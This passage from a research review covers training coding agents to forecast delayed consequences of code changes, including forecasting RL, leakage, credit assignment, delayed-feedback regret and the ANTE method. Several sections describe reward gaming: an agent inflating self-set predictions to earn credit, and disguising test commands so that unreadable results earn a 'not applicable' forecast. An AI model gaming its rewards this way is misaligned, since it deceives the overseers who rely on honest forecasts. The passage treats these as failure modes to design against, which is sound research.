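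The experiments covered three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two methods had the best AUROC (0.70 to 0.84) and the best Brier score, ahead of methods that used only the probabilities of the words the model wrote. The experiments did not compare the probes with the agent's stated confidence. Averaging over every action also meant that the tested forecast was available only after the work was complete.

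Each model attempted each task only once, so the probes may have detected only how hard the task was and nothing about the attempt itself. The same doubt applies to *Doomed from the Start* (2026), in which a probe predicted failure in a crafting game after a single round with an AUROC of up to 0.86. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same software task by two other models, their probes averaged only 0.51 at early steps. The internal numbers did identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on, and knowing the project is enough to give some information about the chance of failure.

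### Passing a test is different from staying safe

Kaddour and colleagues, Hathidara, and Mammen and colleagues all judge success at the end of the task. One study uses software tests, another checks whether the agent reached the goal of a game or shopping trip, and the third uses automatic checks of code and database answers. These labels are available almost immediately, which makes the experiments practical, but they can't record later consequences. The change that dropped the column passed all of its project's tests, so it would count as a success even though it later broke the finance export. An agent that became better at forecasting those tests would have been more confident about that change.

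Calibration learned this way may not hold in production either. Between 65% and 78% of attempts on SWE-bench Pro failed, whereas the share of merged changes that cause harm is usually far lower. A team could rescale the forecasts once it had enough of its own outcomes, but the forecasts might also rank changes in the wrong order of risk. Deleting a column takes a few lines of code and is unlikely to fail a test, so an agent that has learned to recognise difficult tasks could rank it among the safest changes, even though it can cause harm in production.

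## How can a model be trained on outcomes that take weeks to arrive?

Most training of coding agents relies on software tests because the results arrive within minutes. *Li²SAO* (2026), a training method, gives an agent's patch a reward of 1 if it passes the tests for the requested fix and breaks no test that passed before, and 0 otherwise. To learn about later consequences, such as the failed finance export, a model needs thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Researchers can either ask the model about past events while hiding the outcomes from it, or ask about future events, store the forecasts and wait for the outcomes.

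### Forecasting events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave a small model the question with news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and the Brier score determined its reward. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

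Training used each question once, in order of date. Repeating the questions led to severe overfitting, because the model had already been trained on their outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190. The model before this training scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, which is probably much larger, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

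Training also went wrong in some runs. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cut this to 8%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Adding penalties for such text made both problems less common.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, developed a procedure that doesn't need a betting site:

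1. Choose a date and collect news articles published up to then, leaving out any with a missing or unclear date.
2. Using only those articles, generate a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled later.
3. Give the question and the articles to the model in training, which reasons about them and states a probability. It does this four times.
4. Give the later news to a second model, which decides whether the event happened. This model never sees the forecasts. If it can't settle the question with high confidence, discard the question.
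5. Grade each forecast with the log score and update the model with GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

The researchers prepared all the questions and answers in advance, so training never had to wait for an outcome. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They then tested it on later questions, including 500 generated in the same way and 293 written by people for Metaculus.

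| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

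On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained model seven times its size. But the model forecast poorly before training; for comparison, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison also lacks a forecaster that always gives the average rate at which such events happen, so some of the improvement may come from learning that rate.

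In both studies the researchers chose what the model read. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, instead trained a model that searched for its own evidence on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. An agent that forecasts the effects of a merge would also have to look for evidence, because judging the column removal mostly means finding out what still reads the column.

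### Asking today and training tomorrow

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that asks about events that haven't happened yet. Every day it draws on 72 websites to produce about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. It keeps 500 of them, spread across different topics, and then follows a daily schedule:

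- **At 20:00**, the agent receives questions that should resolve the next day. It makes four attempts at each and must search the web at least once per attempt. The system saves the question, the time, every search with its results, and the final probability.
- **At 20:30 the next day**, the system looks up the outcomes, adds each outcome and its Brier reward to the saved attempts, and uses them to update the model with GRPO.

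The system has to save the search results because the same search a day later could return different pages, which might contain the answer. The training step can then reward the agent for how it used the information it had at the time. That step leaves the text of the search results out of the update because the agent didn't write it.

On average, 36% of the outcomes weren't available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded those questions. At that rate, about 320 questions a day remained for training, or about 2,600 over the eight-day experiment. Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved a copy of each model after every day, and later tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The models also got better at multiple-choice and numerical questions, which weren't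 part of the training. This suggests that they had learned more than how often the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes.

FutureWorld waits only a day for outcomes. With a 30-day window, the first update would come after a month, and every later update would use forecasts at least a month old. The rule of discarding questions with missing outcomes would also need to change. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded questions could have resolved a few days later. In software, the cases that take longest to settle may include the failures that are hardest to trace, so discarding them could leave a team training on the easier failures.

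### How the answer can leak into the question

In FutureWorld, the outcome doesn't exist when the agent makes its forecast, so it can't leak. With past events, a model may already have read about the outcome during its original training. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four leading models about 1,300 betting questions that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. A model scored 1 for recalling the right outcome with accurate supporting facts, 0.5 for the right outcome with factual errors, and 0 for the wrong outcome. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 across models and topics.

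Even a vague memory of an event can improve a model's score considerably. Suppose a model with no memory of an event gives it a 20% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.64. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that half of the leaked information gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. A model trained on such scores would learn to rely on memories that it won't have for a new pull request.

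The usual precaution is to use only events from after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date for a meeting held in mid-November when the prompt said its cutoff was November, though it may have guessed the date. The paper recommends leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date instead.

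Researchers also look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than after it, but Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't distinguish memory from up-to-date knowledge. They tested five models on questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, and four still did significantly better on the older questions, because their general knowledge was more up to date for that period. A better test is to compare the model with one whose training ended earlier, or to look for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff.

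Search results can also reveal the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 past Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, with Google set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some publishers had updated old pages without changing the date, and some old articles had a sidebar with recent headlines. If a complete timeline doesn't mention an event, that can also reveal that the event never happened.

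On 93 questions with such a leak, a model scored 0.24 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.11 when it read the leaking pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a stored copy of the web from the right date. OpenForecaster, one of the training systems that Ye and colleagues list, also retrieves its news offline.

The choice of questions can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had already resolved when a researcher selected it in 2025, the answer must be no. Questions written from later news have a similar problem because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

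The three training studies guard against these leaks in different ways:

| Study | Memory | Documents | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | All test forecasts come after the last training outcome | Only earlier headlines; for the test, another model looks for leaks | Test questions were due to close before the researchers collected them |
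| *Future-as-Label* | Training events resolve after the model's cutoff | Only articles dated before the forecast | Questions come only from the earlier articles |
| *FutureWorld* | No outcome exists yet | No outcome exists yet | Questions come first, but unresolved ones drop out |

None of the precautions for past events is complete. *Future-as-Label* doesn't give the model's cutoff date, and it relies on publishers' dates, so an article that was updated later could still be included. The order of training can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues note that a model that has just been trained on the result of an election can predict fairly well who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on events up to shortly before the one it is forecasting, so it gets little practice at forecasting further ahead.

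### From hospital notes to merge decisions

The same method works on records that never appear in the news. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used MIMIC-III, a restricted database of intensive-care records. For each of 702 hospital admissions, they chose a random moment before discharge. A language model read the notes up to that moment and wrote roughly ten questions, such as whether the patient would need dialysis before going home. The later notes supplied the answers.

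They trained gpt-oss-120b on 6,400 of these questions and tested it on 500 about other patients. Before training, its Brier score was 0.199, no better than always forecasting the average rate of 25%. Training lowered it to 0.145, about the same as GPT-5's. It also reduced the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040 and raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. Some of the accuracy may come from memory, because MIMIC-III might have been in either model's original training data.

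A software team's records have the same structure, with evidence first and consequences later. Here is how a team could replay the decision to drop the Name column:

1. Restore the code as it was just before the merge, along with the pull request, its discussion, the test logs, and the query logs and incident reports that existed then.
2. Ask for the probability that a revert or a traced incident will follow within 30 days if the team merges the change as it stands.
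3. Look up the outcome in records that the model can't open. For the Name column the answer is "no", because the export failed only on day 41.
4. Collect several forecasts, score each one against that outcome, and update the model.

One outcome is enough to score all the forecasts, because they are about the same finished change. But the replay trains the model only to forecast, not to write safer changes, since a new version of the change would have no recorded outcome.

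The team would have to watch for the same leaks. A colleague may have commented "this broke the finance export" on the old pull request, or the code-hosting site may have added a link to the later repair. The team should ask the same question about every change, because only someone who had read the incident report would think to ask whether the quarterly export will fail, so that question would hint at the answer. If the project is public, the model may have memorized the repair. Changes used for testing should come after the last training outcome, so the gap between the last training change and the first test change should be at least as long as the outcome window.

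Some companies already have labels showing which code changes caused incidents. Kurup and colleagues extracted labels from 377 Amazon incident reports that listed a change as the cause, keeping only the commits they could reliably link to an incident. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes another large company that traces outages to individual changes. Harmful examples may still be scarce. A training set as large as the one in *Future-as-Label* would contain about 256 harmful changes at Prime Video's rate of 5%, but only about nine at Meta's rate of 0.17%.

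### What past changes can't teach

The biggest limitation of replaying past changes is that people or older models wrote most of them. Suppose removing a column rarely caused trouble in the past because the engineers who did it had usually asked the finance department first. A model could learn that such removals are safe, and then be overconfident when an agent removes a column without asking. A replay of human changes also lacks the agent's record of its own searches, failed commands and doubts, which the agent could use to judge its work.

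Records of agents' changes only partly solve this, because their outcomes also depend on the reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of merged agent pull requests had needed reviewer feedback or human commits. If such a change proves harmless, the reviewer may be the reason. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that people merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. A model trained on carefully reviewed changes could underestimate the risk of unreviewed ones.

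The same study found that outcomes varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for human ones. Of its 392 repositories, 285 received pull requests from only one agent, so a model trained on such data could easily credit the agent for the project's caution. The replay also leaves out every change the team rejected.

A simulation can let the new model make the decisions itself. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) replays a simulated business up to a chosen morning, then has the model continue from there four times with the same history and the same future random events. The consequences of the model's own choices can then be compared, which isn't possible with a company's merge records.

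The closest precedent in real software is the risk model that Abreu and colleagues trained on Meta's past diffs, but it scored other people's changes rather than its own. A search of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study of an agent trained on how its own merge claims turned out in production. The search didn't cover news reports or company websites, so unpublished or commercial work may exist.

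A team could start collecting the missing data now by saving each claim its agent makes, along with everything the agent had read, as FutureWorld does. The labels would then describe the agent's own changes. By the time enough labels had arrived, though, the team would probably be using a newer model.

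## Why does a long delay make it hard to tell which action earned the reward?

Suppose the agent's claim about the Name column had covered 90 days instead of 30. On day 41 the quarterly export fails, and the incident review traces the failure to the dropped column. The team can then grade the claim in seconds by looking up the stored statement, which put the risk of harm at 5%, and computing a Brier score of 0.90. The delay postpones the grade but doesn't make it harder to compute, because the label applies to one stored statement.

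Using the same label to improve the agent's work is much harder. The agent may have taken 50 steps before the merge, including searches, edits and test runs. Most of them were harmless or useful, and the label doesn't identify the ones that did the damage. A team that merges 20 changes a day will also have merged about 800 more by day 41, and one of those may be part of the cause. For example, the export may have read from a copy of the table until another team pointed it at the original on day 10. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier actions earned a later reward.

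Delay can mean many steps or many days. A computer can play a game of chess in a second, but dozens of moves may separate the decisive mistake from the result. Merging a pull request is a single step, but its outcome can take three months to appear. The dropped column has both kinds of delay, and they cause different problems.

### How a reward travels back through 50 steps

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the return (the total reward of an attempt) that the agent can expect after each action. Monte Carlo learning waits until each attempt ends, then averages the returns of all attempts that included the action. These averages become accurate over many attempts, but they are noisy because everything else in an attempt also affects its return. Suppose searching other repositories before dropping a column cuts the risk of harm from 2% to 1%. A team would need about 2,300 attempts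 with the search and 2,300 without it to detect the difference reliably, as with the 1% and 2% forecasts in an earlier section.

GRPO has the same weakness. The version analysed in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt fails, training discourages the step that read GitLab's migration guide as much as the step that dropped the column. Training favours the useful step over the harmful one only after many attempts, some of which include the first without the second.

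Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step part of the way towards the estimate for the next one. Consider a chain of 50 steps with a reward of 1 at the end, where every estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, so that each update covers a tenth of the gap:

- After the first attempt, the estimate for step 50 is 0.1 and all the others are still 0.
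- After the second attempt, the estimate for step 49 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- After the 50th attempt, the reward reaches step 1 for the first time, as an estimate of 0.1⁵⁰. That is a 1 in the 50th decimal place.

More attempts improve the estimate for step 1, but slowly. It is about two millionths after 250 attempts and reaches half the true value after about 500. Until then, it is biased because it mostly reflects the arbitrary starting value.

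*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. The chain above is a milder case because the learning rate is fixed and the path is the same every time, so doubling its length only about doubles the number of attempts needed. But even 500 attempts are too many if each one ends with a merge and a 90-day wait.

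### RUDDER's answer: reward each step by the change in the prediction

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed to replace the late reward with immediate ones. They train a model on completed attempts to predict the final return from the steps taken so far. Each step then receives the change in that prediction. Here is how this might look for the dropped column, where the return is 1 if the change proves harmless and 0 if it causes harm:

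| Step | Predicted return | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| Reads the service's code | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Deletes the code that mentions Name | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Writes a script that drops the column at once | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Total | | 0.25 |

The script lowers the predicted return from 0.7 to 0.2, so it receives −0.5. The agent no longer has to infer from hundreds of attempts that the script was the bad step.

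The rewards add up to the final prediction because every prediction in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If g₁, g₂, …, g_T are the predictions and the prediction before the request counts as 0, then:

g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) = g_T

When the export fails, the true return is 0, but the final prediction was 0.25. Adding the difference, −0.25, to the last step makes the total match the true return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that dividing the return differently among the steps doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the total stays the same. Poor predictions therefore slow learning without changing the best policy.

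A step can also lower the prediction merely by revealing a problem. Suppose the agent searches the company's code and discovers the finance export. The predicted return falls, and the simple scheme in the table would penalize the search even though it was a good idea. The theory behind RUDDER avoids this by comparing predictions made after the agent has chosen an action but before the result appears. The drop then counts towards the next step, where it lowers the reward for every possible action by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which action looks best.

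In artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo learning and exponentially faster than TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning that passes rewards back over several steps at a time. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly those with long delays.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, instead learn a reward for each step directly, so that the rewards in every attempt add up to its return. Adding up the rewards for every step of a long attempt takes a lot of computation, so they estimate the total from a random sample of steps. For an attempt of 50 steps, they might add up the rewards for 10 of them and multiply the sum by five.

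The method worked well on simulated robots, where a return such as the distance covered is a sum over steps. Software outcomes are less additive, since one overlooked report can break an export even if the other 49 steps were good. There are also far fewer returns than steps, so many ways of dividing the returns among the steps fit the data equally well. The random sampling biases the method towards even divisions, which was crucial to the results with robots but would spread some of the blame for the dropped column over harmless steps.

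### Step-by-step credit for language-model agents

Many training methods for language models don't divide credit among steps. For example, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats a complete response as one action. Hathidara's method, described earlier, rewards each step separately for the confidence stated there, but gives every step the same credit for the final outcome. ANTE, which the next section covers, derives per-step credit from verified forecasts.

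Another approach is to restart the agent several times from the same point and compare the results, as in the previous section's simulated business. A team could restart its agent just before the drop script, but would then have to merge each version into an identical copy of the company and wait 90 days.

Under any method, an agent must not be free to set the predictions that determine its reward. If the reward for each step were the change in the agent's own stated chance of success, the agent could state 10% at the start and 95% at the end and earn a total of 0.85 without improving the code. Correcting the total once the outcome is known would remove this gain, but only after 90 days, and the agent could still choose which steps appear to deserve the credit.

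The predictions should therefore come from a separate model trained on real outcomes. That model could still be skewed if its input includes the agent's messages, because training would then favour reassuring messages. Giving the model only the code changes and the results of commands would be safer. If the agent states its own chances of success, a proper scoring rule can grade them against the outcome, so that an inflated number reduces the agent's reward.

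### What late labels cost when each decision is a single step

A delay measured in days causes problems even when it is clear which action earned the reward. Suppose a program assigns each task to one of two coding agents and receives a reward of 1 if the agent's change proves harmless. The program must keep assigning tasks while it waits to learn whether earlier changes were harmless.

Researchers measure the cost of such learning by its regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the total reward the learner received:

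regret after n decisions = max over fixed strategies a of Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t)

Here r_t(a) is the reward that strategy a would have earned on decision t, and a_t is the strategy the learner chose. If always using the better agent would have produced 980 harmless changes out of 1,000, and the learner's choices produced 950, the learner's regret is 30.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show that the effect of delay depends on how the outcomes arise. In a stochastic problem, each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so each agent has a fixed failure rate. In an adversarial problem, outcomes can follow any sequence. Nobody has to be working against the learner, since the term also covers projects and agents that change over time. Let G be the expected largest number of labels outstanding at once, and f(n) a bound on the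 regret without delay:

| Problem | Bound on regret with delay | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | f(n) + a constant × G | Adds to regret |
| Adversarial | (1 + G) × f(n / (1 + G)) | Multiplies regret |

With 20 decisions a day and a 90-day wait for every label, 1,800 labels are outstanding at once. A typical bound without delay grows like √n. Setting all constants to 1, the bounds are:

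| Decisions | No delay | Stochastic, 90-day delay | Adversarial, 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 141 | about 1,940 | about 6,000 |
| 200,000 | 447 | about 2,250 | about 19,000 |

In the stochastic case, delay causes a one-time loss at the start. Old labels are as informative as new ones, so after 200,000 decisions the bound has fallen to about 1% of the decisions made. In the adversarial case it is still almost 10% at that point, because delay multiplies the bound by √1,801, or about 42, however long the learning goes on.

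The algorithm behind the adversarial bound runs copies of an ordinary learner, and each copy waits for its label before making another decision. With 1,800 labels outstanding, the algorithm needs 1,801 copies, so over 20,000 decisions each copy makes only about 11 and learns very little.

A few very late labels do little harm. Joulani and colleagues show that when delays are random and independent of one another, G depends mainly on the average delay. If the average is 1,800 decisions, G is at most about 2,090 over 20,000 decisions, even if some labels take years. But the adversarial bound also assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the delay. With code changes, the choices do affect it. A harmful change can get its label before the window closes, so assigning tasks to the riskier agent makes some labels arrive sooner.

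*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) applies the same theory to forecasts that should be calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases, such as database changes or changes to one service. It shows how to turn an online learner into a forecaster whose total calibration error is no larger than the learner's regret. If the learner tolerates delay, this guarantee extends to outcomes that arrive late or are censored. A long delay still raises the regret, which weakens the guarantee, and a calibrated forecaster may still be poor at telling risky changes from safe ones.

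### When the label concerns an older model

If a company updates its agent every day, the label that arrives at the end of a 90-day window describes the work of a model 90 versions old. This gap between the version that acted and the version now in training is called policy staleness.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) measures staleness as the gap between the model version that wrote each token and the version being trained, averaged over all the tokens in an attempt. It separates the staleness that builds up while the model is writing from the staleness that builds up while the finished attempt waits to be used. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an attempt, version 12 writes the second half, and the attempt is used to train version 20. The gaps are 10 and 8, for an average of 9, of which 1 comes from writing and 8 from waiting. For a merged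 change, nearly all of the staleness comes from waiting. Li and colleagues reduce waiting by discarding surplus attempts from an overfull queue, but this doesn't help when the label itself takes 90 days.

Stale data are a problem because they reflect what the old model tended to do, while training has to improve the new one. A common correction weights each attempt by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce it than the old one. This weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios for every token in the attempt, so small differences compound quickly. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a 1% higher probability than the old model did, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that one attempt dominates the update.

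Training methods therefore limit the weights, which introduces some bias. Suppose four attempts at a task have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 3.5, and the limit is 1.28. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, drops the fourth attempt. A method by He and colleagues instead limits the average weight, which is 1.5 here, by multiplying all four weights by 0.85. This keeps the fourth attempt, whose probability has risen the most from the old model to the new one.

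### Experiments with stale data

He and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems. After an initial queue ran out, every attempt used for training was exactly 128 updates old. On 500 test problems, their method reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for TIC-GRPO and 35.3% for ordinary GRPO. Without the delay, all three methods ended at about the same accuracy.

Zhang and Zhang avoid these weights. They subtract a penalty from each response's reward, which grows as the model becomes more likely to give that response relative to a recent reference copy. They then train the model to make the adjusted reward equal for all responses to the same problem. The best policy under the penalty meets this condition no matter which model wrote the responses, so older responses remain usable.

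They tested this by freezing a copy of a small model, collecting its answers to mathematics problems, and using them for a number of updates before making a new copy. The table shows the average accuracy on five sets of problems:

| Method | New copy every 8 updates | New copy every 128 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang's method | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| AGRO, a similar earlier method | 45.1% | 40.9% |
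| GRPO | 42.6% | 39.0% |

Performance held up at every interval tested from 8 to 128 updates. But even at the longest interval, the model regularly got fresh data, so the data it trained on were between 0 and 127 updates old, or about 64 on average. When Zhang and Zhang trained on one fixed collection of answers, accuracy on one set of problems rose from 33.0% to 59.8% over 240 updates and then declined. AGRO and a version of GRPO with limited weights also peaked at 240 updates.

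Li and colleagues found that training was more sensitive to stale data. Allowing older data slowed early learning, most clearly at the highest limit they tried, only eight updates. They also trained a model to solve mathematics problems over several turns by writing and running code, which is closer to what a coding agent does. Accuracy was 45.1% when the model waited for fresh data, 29.2% when it trained on whatever was in the queue, and 47.9% with their filter.

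### Why a lag of 128 updates doesn't settle a delay of months

A lag of 90 daily versions can be much longer than a lag of 128 updates, because one day's version may include many updates. At 100 updates a day, a 90-day-old attempt is 9,000 updates behind. He and colleagues derive a bound on how fast their method converges. It suggests that when a constant lag doubles, the method needs about six times as many updates for the bound to stay as good as it would be without delay.

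The experiments also varied only the age of the model. The answer to a mathematics problem is the same after three months, and a program can check it without error. A software project changes during that time, so the lesson from an old failure may no longer apply. For example, the team may have moved the finance export to a new system that doesn't read the table. The labels for software failures are also less reliable, because someone has to trace each failure to its cause.

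The amount of data needed is also a problem. He and colleagues used 51,200 attempts, 64 for each of 800 updates. A team that merges 20 of its agent's changes a day would need seven years to collect that many outcomes.

In both mathematics studies, the model also learns by comparing eight responses to the same problem, but a team merges only one version of a change. For forecasts, the team can avoid both this limitation and the staleness by replaying the old change, as described in the previous section, and having the current model make the forecasts.

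## Can an agent learn the consequences of a change by running it in a test system?

A team that waits 90 days for an outcome learns about only one version of the change. With a copy of its software that can be reset, the team can get part of the answer much sooner. The agent predicts what its change will do, a program runs the change in the copy, and the result shows whether the prediction was right. The program can then reset the copy and run a different change from the same starting point. For example, the agent might predict that the search page will still load after the Name column is removed, and running the change in the copy would test this within minutes.

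Coding agents already train in copies like this, because each attempt runs in its own container (an isolated environment that holds the project and its tools). But the agent usually acts without first stating a forecast, then reads the result.

### ANTE: a forecast before every action

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, train a coding agent to forecast the result of each action before taking it. Before every command, the agent writes three things:

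- a one-sentence summary of what it has established so far
- a forecast of whether the check in this command will pass or fail ("not applicable" if the command contains no check), and whether the command will exit without an error
- a decision to trust the forecast or to abstain

Suppose the agent has rewritten a function and is about to run the tests. It forecasts that they will pass and trusts the forecast. A fixed program then reads the actual result from the output, so nobody has to judge whether the forecast was right. An agent that abstains still writes a forecast and runs the command, but it doesn't trust the forecast. Without the option to abstain, a reward for accuracy would encourage the agent to guess even when it has no way of knowing the result.

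In training, the agent first imitates 12,500 successful attempts by stronger models, in which a program has filled in the forecasts from the log of what happened next. This teaches the agent the format, but also teaches it to state results that it couldn't have known. Reinforcement learning then corrects this habit by scoring the agent's forecasts against the results of its own commands, over eight new attempts at each task. The log score trains the forecast, and a separate reward trains the decision to trust it or abstain.

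### How much a wrong forecast costs

A correct forecast that the agent trusted earns a reward α, and a wrong one costs a penalty γ. If the forecast has a probability p of being right, trusting it earns pα − (1 − p)γ on average. Ge and colleagues want this to be positive only when p is above a target accuracy q, so they set:

γ = α × q/(1 − q)

With a target of 90%, q/(1 − q) is 0.9/0.1, so the penalty for a wrong forecast is nine times the reward for a right one. If α is 1, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores zero on average, because nine rewards of 1 cancel one penalty of 9. An agent that is right 80% of the time loses an average of 1 point per forecast.

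ANTE's own settings are much more lenient. The reward is 0.05 and the penalty 0.0625, which puts the target at about 56%. Abstaining also carries a 0.02 penalty, so trusting a forecast is better than abstaining when the forecast has more than a 38% chance of being right. If a command will exit normally and can only pass or fail, the more likely result has at least a 50% chance, so the agent does best to forecast that result and trust the forecast every time. The decision to trust is therefore weak evidence of how sure the agent is. A team that wanted to act on "safe to merge" would need a far higher target, or a stated probability that can be graded with a proper scoring rule.

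The researchers also had to stop the agent from earning rewards for forecasting results it could bring about at will. For example, it could disguise a test command so that the program couldn't read the result, and then correctly forecast "not applicable", so that forecast earns no reward.

### How forecasts give credit to single steps

GRPO normally gives every step of an attempt the same credit. ANTE adjusts the credit of each step that ran a check with a readable result:

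1. Add up the rewards for trusting and abstaining from that step to the end of the attempt.
2. Compare the total with the average for all steps with the same forecast, across all attempts at the task. A step where the agent forecast a pass is compared with other forecasts of a pass, wherever they came in their attempts.
3. Make the same comparison using only steps where the agent also made the same decision to trust or abstain.
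4. Average the two differences, rescale the result, and add it to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt.

Ge and colleagues give an example in which only one of three attempts solves the task. The table shows one of the failed attempts, which has an ordinary advantage of −0.33. The last column shows the values after the paper's rescaling.

| Check | Forecast and decision | Reward | Total from here on | Final credit |
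|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fail, abstained | −0.02 | −0.1025 | −0.96 |
| Second | Pass, trusted, wrong | −0.0625 | −0.0825 | −0.54 |
| Third | Pass, abstained | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

The agent receives somewhat less blame for abstaining at the third check, because the trusted forecasts of a pass in this example were all wrong. The first check is assigned the most blame, even though the damaging mistake came later, because its total includes everything that followed.

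ANTE doesn't adjust the credit for edits, because an edit doesn't run a check. The edit that broke the code gets the same credit as every other edit in the attempt, and the adjustment goes to the test run that exposed the damage. ANTE therefore mainly rewards the agent for understanding the state of its code when it runs a test. In the recorded attempts, only 13% of steps ran a check with a readable result.

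Another way to judge a single step is to compare it with actions the agent considered but didn't take. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in text games. The agent proposes several actions and carries out one. One model predicts each action's result, and another estimates the chance of finishing the game from there. Actions with a better estimated chance than the alternatives get more credit. On simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate from 63.5% to 87.5%.

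The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on what the agent had already seen. In a separate test, the model predicted the game's next message exactly in 99.7% of cases where the message followed from earlier ones, but in only 26% of cases where it revealed objects the agent hadn't seen before. An agent has the same problem if it drops a database column without having seen every program that reads it.

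### What ANTE's training achieved

During reinforcement learning, the largest model's forecasts went from 44% to 69% correct on steps with a readable check. It's hard to tell how much of this gain is foresight. In the recorded attempts, 63% of the definite forecasts were "pass", so an agent that always forecast a pass would have been right about that often in those attempts. As an agent gets better at fixing bugs, more of its tests also pass, which makes "pass" a safer guess.

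The effect on the agent's work is clearer, because the researchers trained other versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model for comparison. The table shows how many problems each solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None for this kind of task | 25.0% |
| Imitation only, without forecasts | 45.8% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, without forecasts | 51.0% |
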